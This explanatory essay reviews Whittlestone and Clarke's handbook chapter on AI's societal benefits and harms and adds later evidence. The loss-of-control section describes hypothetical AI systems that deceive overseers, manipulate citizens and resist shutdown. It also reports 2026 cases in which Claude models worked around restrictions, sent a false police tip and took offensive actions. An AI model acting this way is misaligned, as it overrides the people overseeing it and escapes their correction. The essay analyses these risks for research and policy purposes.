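# Whittlestone and Clarke on AI capabilities and the challenges they raise for society

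## What the chapter is and how it is organised

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), by Jess Whittlestone and Sam Clarke, is a short survey of how artificial intelligence may help or harm society. It is the second chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a large reference work for researchers and students. Whittlestone and Clarke describe three kinds of benefit and five kinds of harm, discuss the disagreements that arise when the same development brings both, and end with recommendations for governance. Their stated aim is to show that the possible effects range widely and that people can act today to shape them; they do not try to predict the future.

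The chapter is also one way of dividing up a very large field of research. A study of AI's consequences can start from something AI systems can do, or from a change in society that would be welcome or unwelcome. The starting point affects which questions researchers think to ask. Whittlestone and Clarke start from the changes in society.

### Authors and publication

The chapter lists both authors as affiliated with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and Whittlestone also with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Whittlestone, who holds a doctorate in behavioural science, had been deputy director of a Cambridge programme on AI futures and had advised several UK government departments. By the time the chapter circulated, she had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme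 risks, where she became head of AI policy in March 2022. Clarke came from computer science and philosophy and, according to CSER, worked at the Leverhulme Centre on the main sources of risk from advanced AI. Clarke later became strategy manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

Whittlestone and Clarke posted a preprint on 22 June 2022. The publisher released the handbook online article by article, ahead of print. According to Princeton University Library's record of *The Oxford handbook of AI governance* (2022), the online date for the whole work is the date of its first article, so it does not establish when this chapter went online. Readings, an Australian bookseller, lists the hardback of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) with a date of 19 April 2024, which fits with Purdue's *Virtual Book Launch* (2024), an online event held three days later.

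The age of the evidence matters more than any of these dates. Whittlestone and Clarke last consulted the web sources in their bibliography in August 2021, and they describe GPT-3 as OpenAI's latest language model. When the hardback came out, its picture of AI was well over two years old and predated ChatGPT, which brought such models to a wide public.

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025) has 49 chapters in nine sections, according to Oxford University Press's listing for the Indian edition. Whittlestone and Clarke's chapter is the second, in the introductory section between Allan Dafoe's overview, *AI Governance*, and a chapter by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit on whose goals AI systems should serve. It gives a broad survey, and later chapters examine single topics in much more depth, including Carissa Véliz's on privacy, Daniel Susskind's on technological unemployment and Daron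 Acemoglu's on AI's harms.

Dafoe's overview, a neighbouring chapter in the handbook, cites Whittlestone and Clarke's chapter in an opening paragraph to support the statement that AI's potential disruptions and risks will be substantial. The overview groups extreme risks into its own four clusters rather than adopting the chapter's categories: inequality and authoritarianism, great-power war, failures of control, and the erosion of values through competition. The reviewer Kevin Macnish called the handbook as a whole a fair starting point for undergraduates and newcomers.

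### The terms

Dafoe's overview uses "AI governance" in two senses. The descriptive sense covers the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. The normative sense adds the aspiration that these should promote good decisions, meaning decisions that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. Governance also happens outside government, for example through a company's rule about who may use its model or a norm among researchers about what to publish. Whittlestone and Clarke describe the task more practically, as taking steps to reduce the risk of harm while letting people enjoy the benefits of innovation.

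Whittlestone and Clarke use "AI system" to mean software that uses machine learning, which builds a mathematical model from data so that a programmer doesn't have to write out the rules. Their examples include estimating from someone's financial history whether they will repay a loan, translating a text, and choosing a move in a board game. Dafoe's broader definition includes any machine capable of sophisticated information processing. The narrower definition suits the chapter because several of its concerns depend on learning from data. For instance, machine learning gives companies a reason to collect more personal information, and developers may not know how a trained model produces its behaviour.

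Three further terms are easy to confuse. A *capability* is something an AI system can do. An *application* is a use of a capability in a particular setting. A *societal effect* is a change in people's lives or institutions, good or bad, that results from applications of AI.

Facial recognition can illustrate all three. The capability is matching a face in one image to the same face in others. Clearview AI built an application on it. The company collected billions of images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites, made a search engine for faces, and licensed it to more than 600 law enforcement agencies without public scrutiny. The societal effect is a shift of power from individuals, who did not agree to this use of their pictures and may not know of it, to the agencies that can now look them up. The capability alone does not determine that effect, since the same matching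 can be used to unlock a phone. In Clearview's case, the effect also depended heavily on the supply of images, who the customers were, and the lack of outside scrutiny.

Whittlestone and Clarke do not define these terms formally, and at one point they write of bans on "capabilities or applications" as if the two raised the same problem. But Whittlestone had already argued for part of the separation. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) objected to sorting research on AI and society into "near-term" and "long-term" work, arguing that these labels mix up how advanced an AI system is with how far into the future its effects reach, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Separating these dimensions draws attention to a neglected combination, the lasting effects of systems that already exist. Research on these effects asks, for example, whether unfair decisions by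 today's algorithms could entrench inequality permanently, and how data-hungry applications will change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this area, and much of the 2022 chapter belongs there too. Clearview, for example, uses an existing capability, but the loss of privacy might be permanent.

### The two difficulties

Before listing any benefits or harms, Whittlestone and Clarke explain why such a list is hard to draw up and hard to act on. One difficulty is empirical. Even the present effects of AI are hard to assess, because they fall widely and unevenly across society, and other technologies and social changes make it hard to say how far AI caused them. For example, some researchers hold that social media recommendation algorithms have made people more polarised and others dispute it, but the companies that hold the data needed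 for a thorough analysis have little incentive to carry one out or to publish the data. Governance also has to rely on predictions about a highly uncertain future, because it works best while an outcome is still open.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), a companion paper from the same month, relates that last problem to the Collingridge dilemma. People can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but they can hardly foresee its effects then. Once the effects are plain, changing course is slow and expensive, or the harm has already occurred. The paper also gives more mundane reasons why rules lag behind technology: developers know more about their products than regulators do, technology companies can pay far higher salaries than governments, and interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. Better forecasting would ease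 the dilemma but would do little about the salaries or the lobbying.

The other difficulty is the normative one of deciding what people ought to want from AI. Many groups have drawn up principles for its use, and agreement on privacy, fairness and autonomy is easy to find in the abstract but harder to keep when the principles are applied. Nearly everyone accepts that AI systems should protect privacy, for example, yet most people would presumably give up some amount or type of privacy if this helped researchers develop life-saving treatments. Different groups and cultures will disagree about how much should be given up and by whom, and there may be no obvious way to decide between them. Medicine is a particularly hard case because, as Whittlestone and Clarke note, it is one of the few applications, along with advertising, that require highly personal data. Many other uses of AI could do without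 such data, so privacy and progress conflict in fewer cases than it may seem.

More evidence would reduce the empirical difficulty but not remove the normative one. Two people could agree on how many lives a medical database would save and how much it would expose about the patients in it, and still disagree about whether to build it. Whittlestone and Clarke therefore want governance to have both good information and ways of making decisions that are politically feasible and that people with different values can accept as legitimate.

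### Benefits, harms and the order of the chapter

The rest of the chapter covers benefits, then harms, then the ethical and political challenges of pursuing the benefits without the harms. It ends with three aims for governance: to enable benefits and limit harms, to get better at assessing and anticipating impacts, and to make decisions despite uncertainty and disagreement. The second aim addresses the empirical difficulty, and the third largely addresses the normative one.

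The first benefit is longer and better lives. A model trained on many past cases can find patterns that help predict what will happen to a particular person. Google Health trained such a model to predict the risk of breast cancer from mammograms, and it outperformed human radiologists. In the terms set out above, this is evidence of a capability. For patients to live longer, hospitals also have to adopt the system and act on its results. The chapter covers those later steps in less detail.

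Whittlestone and Clarke next discuss society's ability to tackle shared problems such as climate change and disease, which AI can improve mainly by modelling complex systems. Machine learning can forecast the next day's electricity demand, for example. With a better picture of supply and demand, grid operators can rely less on highly polluting plants and manage sources whose output varies. Whittlestone and Clarke also cite a study of an Italian tax rebate, which found that even a simple algorithm could have made the programme more effective had officials used it.

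The remaining benefit, moral progress and cooperation, is the most speculative. By moral progress, Whittlestone and Clarke mean changes such as people taking seriously the suffering of a wider range of people and animals. They describe a proposal for a "Socratic" AI assistant that would supply evidence for and against a moral position, clarify its concepts, check its logic and make users aware of their own limitations, while leaving the decision to the user. They also suggest that better machine translation could lower practical barriers to cooperation between countries. Translation software already exists, but making the world more cooperative would take much more. Later in the chapter, they say that uses of AI for cooperation and moral reasoning seem underexplored, partly because academia often rewards theory over applications and profitable work in industry does not always benefit society.

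These pages are about what AI could do if people directed it well, and are not a case for building it faster. In a 2023 profile, TIME quoted Whittlestone as "somewhat skeptical" of companies that keep promising that large benefits to society will come soon if everyone lets them push ahead.

The five harms are more likely or more severe conflict, greater vulnerability to attack or accident, concentration of power, damage to society's ability to solve problems, and loss of control of the future to AI systems.

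None of these eight headings names an AI technique or ability. The chapter has an ordering by effect, in which each part begins from a benefit or harm and brings in capabilities as causes. One result is that the same capability turns up in several places. AI applied to science counts as a benefit when it speeds up the search for medicines, and comes back under conflict as a possible aid to weapons design. Language models appear under both the concentration of power and the loss of control. A reader who wanted to know everything that better language models might bring about would have to collect the pieces. (Whittlestone had tried the opposite arrangement a year earlier, in a study of deep reinforcement learning with Kai Arulkumaran and Matthew Crosby.)

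Whittlestone and Clarke do not explain in the chapter how they arrived at their eight categories, but their companion paper gives some idea of how they work. For that paper, they surveyed the literature on AI's effects on society and picked out those that could matter for the very long term, meaning effects that change the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction, lock in important features of the world, or otherwise alter how good the future is at every later point. They then grouped these effects into five areas: science; cooperation and conflict; power and inequality; how societies form beliefs and solve problems; and the values that steer humanity's future. The paper, like the handbook chapter, is organised by effect, but it puts good and bad possibilities side by side within each area. The chapter separates them, so that cooperation falls under benefits and conflict under harms.

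Grouping harms this way rests on judgement, and no test can show that the list is complete or that its items do not overlap. Some clearly do overlap, since false and misleading information online appears under both the concentration of power and society's ability to solve problems. Dafoe raises the broader concern that most descriptions of AI's impacts leave out the underlying mechanisms. An ordering by effect is open to this objection unless the cause of each harm is also given.

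Whittlestone and Clarke do try to fill them in, and in this limited sense their approach is still based on capabilities. For each harm, they start from current trends and ask what would become more worrying as AI systems grow more capable and more widespread. These two changes need not happen together. Driverless cars that misread an altered road sign become a bigger danger simply because more of them are on the road, whereas losing control of the future to AI would require systems able to do most of the work in the economy.

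## How the chapter connects AI capabilities to five harms

Each harm in the chapter depends on a series of steps. First, an AI system has some ability, or lacks one that people assume it has. Then someone uses the system, and conditions such as competition, weak oversight or existing inequality make that use harmful. Whittlestone and Clarke seldom write these steps out in order, since each harm gets about a page or less, but readers can reconstruct most of them from the text. Some steps have much better evidence than others, and the evidence is often strongest for the capability.

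### Conflict

AI could worsen conflict most directly through weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Whittlestone and Clarke cite a 2021 UN report suggesting that such weapons may already have been used in combat in Libya. They also cite an argument that swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones count as weapons of mass destruction, and that they would be safer to transport and harder to detect than most others. The capability largely exists and armies have obvious reasons to use it, but the scale of the harm is in doubt. In their companion survey, Clarke and Whittlestone say they find it hard to describe a plausible way for autonomous weapons to lead directly to a global catastrophe, although they think the spread of these weapons would raise the risk of one.

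Automation could also escalate a conflict unintentionally. Border patrol systems might fire on each other by accident, or a prediction system might wrongly warn of an imminent attack. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar stock market crash over about 36 minutes. A military version could be worse, because there is no authority above the states involved to enforce a failsafe. The analogy shows how quickly automated systems can go wrong together, but the argument also depends heavily on armed forces giving their systems as much freedom as traders did, which the analogy cannot show. Clarke and Whittlestone say that keeping humans involved would only partly help, since automation would still make military decisions faster and more complex.

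AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends partly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after an enemy has struck first. It could do this by collecting and processing data well enough to find launch facilities that used to be secure. This would be a structural harm, in which a system works as intended and nobody misuses it, but it changes states' incentives. A state that believes its weapons are exposed may feel pressure to use them early. It is uncertain whether AI could ever find enough of an opponent's weapons to make a first strike look safe, but fear of this might be destabilising even if the technology fell short.

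The remaining route is biological. The chapter suggests that AI could calculate the most dangerous genome sequences for a virus, and the companion survey adds that AI could make it easier to create pathogens with relatively little expertise. The first claim is about design and the second is about skill, and a design can't harm anyone until someone is able to make the virus in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, who had minimal laboratory experience, worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language models of the time, with the usual safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with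 AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

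The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in mid-2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong. The models it tested are also now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. They caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

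### Attacks and accidents

Several of the dangers in this part of the chapter come from things AI does badly. Researchers altered an image of a stop sign too slightly for people to notice, and a model for reading traffic signs classified it as a yield sign. Whittlestone and Clarke infer that an attacker could use stickers or paint to make a driverless car misread a sign. This is plausible, but it is harder to do with a physical sign than with an image, because a moving car sees the sign from several angles. The car might also have a map that shows where the stop signs are.

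AI can cause harm by accident, without any attacker. If many cars rely on similar vision software, the same bad weather could make them all fail at once, causing many crashes and disrupting supply chains. Human drivers don't usually all make the same mistake at the same moment. The chapter extends this concern to the infrastructure that runs large parts of society, where simultaneous failures could, at the extreme, put civilisation at risk of collapse. This extension has the least support, because it assumes that operators would let several essential systems fail together and would keep no adequate fallback.

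Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that having a person approve important decisions will always work as a safeguard. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It could lead to more autonomous systems, and developers would face commercial pressure to deploy them. A person can't do much to oversee decisions that are too fast to follow or too obscure to understand.

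Competition could make all this worse, since companies and governments that see AI as a race have an incentive to spend less on safety. An account of capabilities alone would leave out this cause. Recent evidence on the effect of competition is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its rival OpenAI were taking measures such as slowing some releases or pausing some training, but that neither was stopping.

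An AI system can give attackers another way in. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. In September a second engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attacker used an already compromised machine and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency. Nine days later the attacker used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to begin moving the money.

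This supports a modest version of the chapter's claim. An AI tool that Binance had adopted in its operations helped the attacker move between computers. But most of the attack relied on familiar methods, and the attacker might have found another route without the tool. The case also differs from the altered stop sign, where the model itself misread its input. The speed of events offers a closer parallel. The attacker took 233 million units of one currency in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, despite Binance's efforts to stop the theft.

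### Concentration of power

The chapter's examples of discrimination are the clearest cases of harm from poor performance. Face recognition software performed many times worse on darker faces, and a system Amazon developed to rank job candidates downgraded those whose CVs indicated that they were female. Better face recognition would reduce the first kind of error, but it would also make surveillance more effective, and the chapter cites its use to monitor Uighurs and other minorities in China. Which effect matters more depends largely on who controls the system and what the law lets them do.

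Whittlestone and Clarke describe a feedback loop among companies. Those with the most data, computing power and research talent can build the best products, which win them a larger share of the market and make it easier to acquire more of all three. Wealthy countries may pull further ahead of poorer ones for similar reasons. The loop continues only if extra resources keep producing better products and rivals cannot catch up, for instance by copying methods or hiring away staff. Whittlestone and Clarke do not examine these conditions closely, which makes this the part of their argument most open to challenge.

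AI systems that help build better AI systems could strengthen the loop. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the GreaterWrong website, quotes Anthropic's statement that recent models can accelerate their own development. The company has therefore limited how well its model Claude Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, and users cannot see when these limits apply. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic presents the limits as a safeguard, but they also mean that the owner of a leading model can withhold a useful research tool from rivals. This gives some reason to expect concentration, though one company's policy does not show how concentrated the market is.

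Automation could concentrate income as well. Reinforcement learning might make robots dexterous enough to replace low-paid manual workers, while language models might take over parts of journalism, creative writing and programming. Displaced knowledge workers would compete for jobs that require social skill and dexterity. These jobs are hard to automate but already badly paid, and the competition would lower wages further. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that this change may happen faster than earlier waves of automation, because people can copy and distribute software instantly and venture capital helps fund its spread.

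The claim that automating tasks will eliminate jobs is less certain than the claim that AI capabilities will automate tasks. A programmer who writes code faster with AI might lose work to it, or customers might want more software because it costs less. The effect on inequality also depends on taxes, welfare and who owns the companies. Whittlestone and Clarke partly allow for this by saying that very unequal effects are plausible "absent major institutional reform". Clarke and Whittlestone describe a more extreme possibility, in which people can no longer earn a living from work and those who own most of the capital and AI systems control the future.

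### Weakened problem-solving

A society's ability to solve problems depends partly on whether its members can share information and trust some of the same sources. The chapter begins with recommendation algorithms, which social media companies use to choose what each person sees. According to the chapter, these algorithms make people more polarised, and polarised groups find it harder to agree on what to do.

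Whittlestone and Clarke note that researchers dispute the first step. They cite a 2017 paper by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, which found that greater internet use was not associated with faster growth in polarisation among demographic groups in the United States. Internet use is only a rough proxy for exposure to recommendation algorithms, so this finding doesn't settle the question. But it makes it hard to treat the algorithms as an established cause of polarisation, and the whole argument depends on that step.

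Persuasion tools could divide people in another way. These AI systems help users persuade others, or adapt their own messages to each listener. They can be beneficial. For example, the *New York Times* published a chatbot that helped users persuade people to get vaccinated against Covid-19. But if many groups used powerful versions to promote many different ideas, society might split into communities with little dialogue between them, even if no group intended this. Researchers have tested in randomised trials whether AI persuades individuals, but it is much harder to test whether millions of successful attempts would divide a society.

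AI-generated false content could reduce trust even if it rarely fools people, because those who know that convincing false content is common may start to doubt reliable sources too. Whittlestone and Clarke attribute vaccine and mask hesitancy during the Covid-19 pandemic largely to insufficient trust in public health advice, and they imagine a deadlier pandemic in which some groups exploit the crisis by spreading misinformation. The Covid-19 example supports the claim that low trust leads to a worse response, but it does not show that AI caused the low trust, and vaccine hesitancy is much older than social media.

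### Loss of control

At present, Whittlestone and Clarke argue, human attempts to shape the world are the only goal-directed process influencing the future. If AI systems made more of the important decisions, humans could lose some or all of their control. This concern rests on two premises:

1. AI systems will become so capable that automating most of the tasks in the economy, from managing critical infrastructure to running corporations, is both possible and desirable.
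2. Despite people's best efforts, they may not understand these systems well enough to be sure that the systems are fully aligned, meaning that they pursue what their operators want.

To support its first premise, the chapter cites investment in AI and the gains developers were getting from larger models, more data and more computing power. Its main example is GPT-3, which could generate working code from a description in ordinary language and act as a chatbot in limited contexts. GitHub Copilot, which suggested code to programmers, was one of the early commercial products.

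These examples are now dated. In 2026, Claude models can operate websites, exploit software flaws to run commands on servers and, according to Anthropic, speed up the development of AI itself. The expectation that AI would become much more capable has held up well. But this evidence mainly concerns whether widespread automation is possible. Whether it is desirable depends on costs, laws and what people want other people to do for them. A company might also automate a decision only because its competitors have, even if everyone would prefer that none had.

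Whittlestone and Clarke think the second premise may be even stronger. Developers search for a model that does well on some objective, without necessarily knowing how it produces its behaviour. A model could do well in training while pursuing an unintended goal. Whittlestone and Clarke imagine a system that is trained to further a company's objectives but learns to maximise quarterly revenue instead. The difference might not be obvious at first, but a more powerful system could eventually collude with auditors and deceive the directors. When they wrote the chapter, methods for examining a model's internal workings lagged well behind its capabilities, so developers could not reliably check what it had learned.

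An example about policing shows how the two premises could combine. The chapter describes it briefly, and the companion survey develops it from a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Suppose developers train AI systems to minimise *reported* crime because they don't know how to train them for the more complex goal of reducing actual crime. At first, policing seems to improve, since the systems make better and faster decisions than people. The authorities come to depend on them and invest less in training human police.

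As the systems become more sophisticated, they find other ways to reduce reported crime, by hiding information about failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they may oppose attempts to shut them down or change their objectives, because a return to human control would make reported crime rise again. Whittlestone and Clarke think a gradual takeover of this kind, across many parts of society, may be more plausible than the better-known scenario of a single AI system rapidly becoming more intelligent and seizing control.

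The early steps are easy to believe. Clarke and Whittlestone note that existing predictive policing algorithms already have a smaller version of the problem, because their designers also aimed them at reported crime. The later steps are much harder to believe, because they require systems that can deceive people so thoroughly that independent checks no longer work. For example, many countries survey households about crimes they have experienced, including ones they never reported, and a growing gap between the survey and the police figures would normally be a warning. Neither premise establishes that such checks would fail, which makes this the weakest step in the argument. People could use a misaligned system widely and still notice the problem in time to correct it.

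Evidence from 2026 bears more directly on the second premise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. In one case in July, a model that had to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

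These cases support the claim that developers cannot be sure how their systems will behave, but they are much weaker evidence that the systems have lasting goals of their own. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was significantly less severe than in cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. In September, it assessed those incidents and called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. A follow-up test was less reassuring. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

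Anthropic was assessing its own products, so its judgements of severity call for some caution. It was still able to intervene. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company had cut off web access across its internal testing, and Fortune reported that it was changing its training. Cutting off a test is relatively easy, but withdrawing an AI system that a police force or an electricity grid could no longer operate without would be much harder, even if everyone agreed that the system was misaligned.

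## Ordering research by capability or by effect

Several AI capabilities contribute to each of the chapter's five harms, and most of them contribute to more than one. A researcher could therefore start from either a capability or a harm, and Whittlestone has tried both. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the year before the chapter, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) started from a single technique and asked how it could affect society.

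### Starting from a technique

Deep reinforcement learning suited this approach because it was improving quickly but was not yet in wide use, which left some time to prepare. A system trained with it had beaten a former world champion at Go, and companies had begun to use it to choose Facebook notifications, trade electronically and cool Google's data centres. Whittlestone and colleagues asked what would follow if this trend continued and led to new, widespread applications. Because the question was conditional, they could look ahead without predicting how fast the field would move.

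Many of their answers follow from the way these systems learn, by trial and error and from a reward that their designers have to specify. Whittlestone and colleagues derive six challenges:

- Human oversight becomes harder. A system that controls a building's energy use might make so many small adjustments that nobody could review them, even afterwards.
- Learning can be dangerous. A system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is hitting a pedestrian.
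- Rewards are difficult to design. One system playing a boat-racing game found that it could score points by driving in circles and knocking over targets, so it never finished the race.
- Developers have a reason to collect more data. A system that manages a city's infrastructure and keeps learning would need a constant supply of information from sensors.
- People could misuse the technique, for instance to learn which messages best persuade each individual or which cyberattacks get past security software.
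- Better robots could take over manual jobs that economists had considered safe because they require dexterity.

Whittlestone and colleagues next examine the technical obstacles that were holding the technique back. Training in the real world is slow, expensive and risky. Designers struggle to write rewards that capture what they want, and trained systems often perform badly in unfamiliar situations. For each obstacle, they ask how progress would affect the six challenges. Better simulations, for example, would let a system make mistakes without hurting anyone. But a company could then develop the system in private and release it only when training was complete, so the public would see fewer warning signs.

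Their best example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from less data, which reduces some concerns and increases others. A more efficient system gives its owner less reason to monitor people, and it needs fewer risky trials in the real world. But it's also easier to deploy where data are scarce or expensive, which makes the problems of oversight and reliability more urgent. Small groups with little data could use it too, including malicious ones. The gain for privacy is uncertain, because a system that keeps learning after deployment would still benefit from a constant stream of data.

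The study's most practical idea is to watch for uneven progress. If companies start to use reinforcement learning in energy or water systems while methods for securing it have hardly improved, there is reason to worry even before an accident happens. An outsider could check for this mismatch without knowing exactly what harm would result.

The expectations in the study have only partly held up. By 2025, the most prominent use of reinforcement learning was in training language models, which developers reward for answers that people prefer, or for solving mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. None of the six challenges concerns this use, and someone who followed the study closely would probably have been watching robots, recommendation systems and smart cities. The concern about rewards does apply to language models, which can also learn to pass a test without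 doing what their developers wanted. Whittlestone and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning would matter, but much of its importance came from being combined with another technique, which is easy to miss when studying one technique alone.

### Starting from an effect

Clarke and Whittlestone worked in the opposite direction in their companion survey. Each of its five areas of long-term effect ends with open questions, some of which lead back to capabilities. On science, they ask what type and level of AI capability could automate a significant part of research in different fields. An answer would show which fields are close to automation, so researchers could study the consequences for those fields first. On conflict, they ask which military decisions armed forces are likely to automate and what mistakes might follow.

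Other questions have little to do with what AI can do. On inequality, Clarke and Whittlestone ask which regulations and institutions led to more equal outcomes in earlier waves of automation. On who or what steers humanity's future, they cite Tokugawa Japan, which largely did without firearms for over two centuries until the threat of Western colonisation forced it to readopt them, against the values of its elite. A study of one AI technique would have little reason to include this example, which shows how competition can push a society into adopting a technology it would rather avoid.

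Starting from an effect can also reveal gaps in research. When Clarke and Whittlestone looked for work on lasting ways in which AI might make societies more equal, they had unusual trouble finding any, and they call for more of it. The disadvantage is that changes in inequality or trust have so many possible causes that it's hard to know what to observe, or when. Starting from an effect also offers no obvious equivalent of the warning sign that uneven technical progress provides.

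Prunkl and Whittlestone help to explain why researchers who start from different ends sometimes talk past each other. They describe four dimensions along which research priorities differ:

1. *Capabilities*: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
2. *Impacts*: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
3. *Certainty*: are the effects well understood or speculative?
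4. *Extremity*: does it consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones?

Each dimension is a spectrum. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the first two are different meanings of "near-term" and "long-term", while certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a topic. They illustrate the confusion with a dispute between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had claimed that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Etzioni argued against him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

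Researchers who merge the first two dimensions, capabilities and impacts, may neglect the lasting effects of existing systems. They may start from a new technique and ignore older systems because these are no longer improving, or start from distant effects and assume that only much more powerful AI could cause them.

### The two orderings in one table

The table below sets capabilities against the chapter's five harms. It is reconstructed from examples in the chapter. Whittlestone and Clarke did not draw one, and someone else could divide the capabilities differently.

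| Capability | Conflict | Attacks and accidents | Concentration of power | Weakened problem-solving | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images and faces | – | Altered road signs; simultaneous car crashes | Surveillance of minorities | – | – |
| Producing text and code | – | – | Propaganda; automation of knowledge work | Isolated communities; lower trust | Automation of most economic tasks |
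| Ranking and recommending | – | – | Biased hiring | Polarisation | – |
| Choosing actions with little supervision | Autonomous weapons; accidental escalation | Infrastructure that people cannot oversee | Replacement of manual workers | – | Systems that pursue unintended goals |
| Analysing scientific and military data | Dangerous viruses; exposed nuclear launch sites | – | – | – | – |

Reading along a row orders research by capability. From the row on text and code, a researcher might ask which of the harms in that row would increase if language models became much better at persuading people, and whether one safeguard could reduce several of them. Reading down a column orders research by effect. From the column on weakened problem-solving, a researcher might ask how much of any decline in trust in public information is due to AI-generated content rather than other causes. Testing models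 could partly answer the first question. The second would require evidence about newspapers, governments and social media, and AI might turn out to contribute very little.

A dash means only that the chapter gives no clear example, so cells with dashes are worth checking. The chapter's pages on attacks and accidents do not mention language models, yet by 2026 such models could exploit software flaws to run commands on servers. The 2021 study had already raised the possibility that attackers would use AI to find ways around security tools, because it examined how people might misuse a particular technique. Working through a row can reveal such omissions. But the table can't show how likely each harm is, and it leaves out the conditions that turn a capability into a harm.

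### From persuasive ability to political influence

Persuasion is a good test of how much those conditions matter, because researchers have recently measured both the ability and some of its effects. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate two steps in persuasion. People must first receive a message and then accept it. An AI system could be extremely good at getting people to accept its messages and still have little influence if few people receive them.

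Evidence on acceptance is strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems or human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with one of the persuaders, and rated the statement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

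The advantage seems to come largely from how much information AI can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the experiments did not test whether they would have had such a conversation otherwise.

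The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations,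 equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

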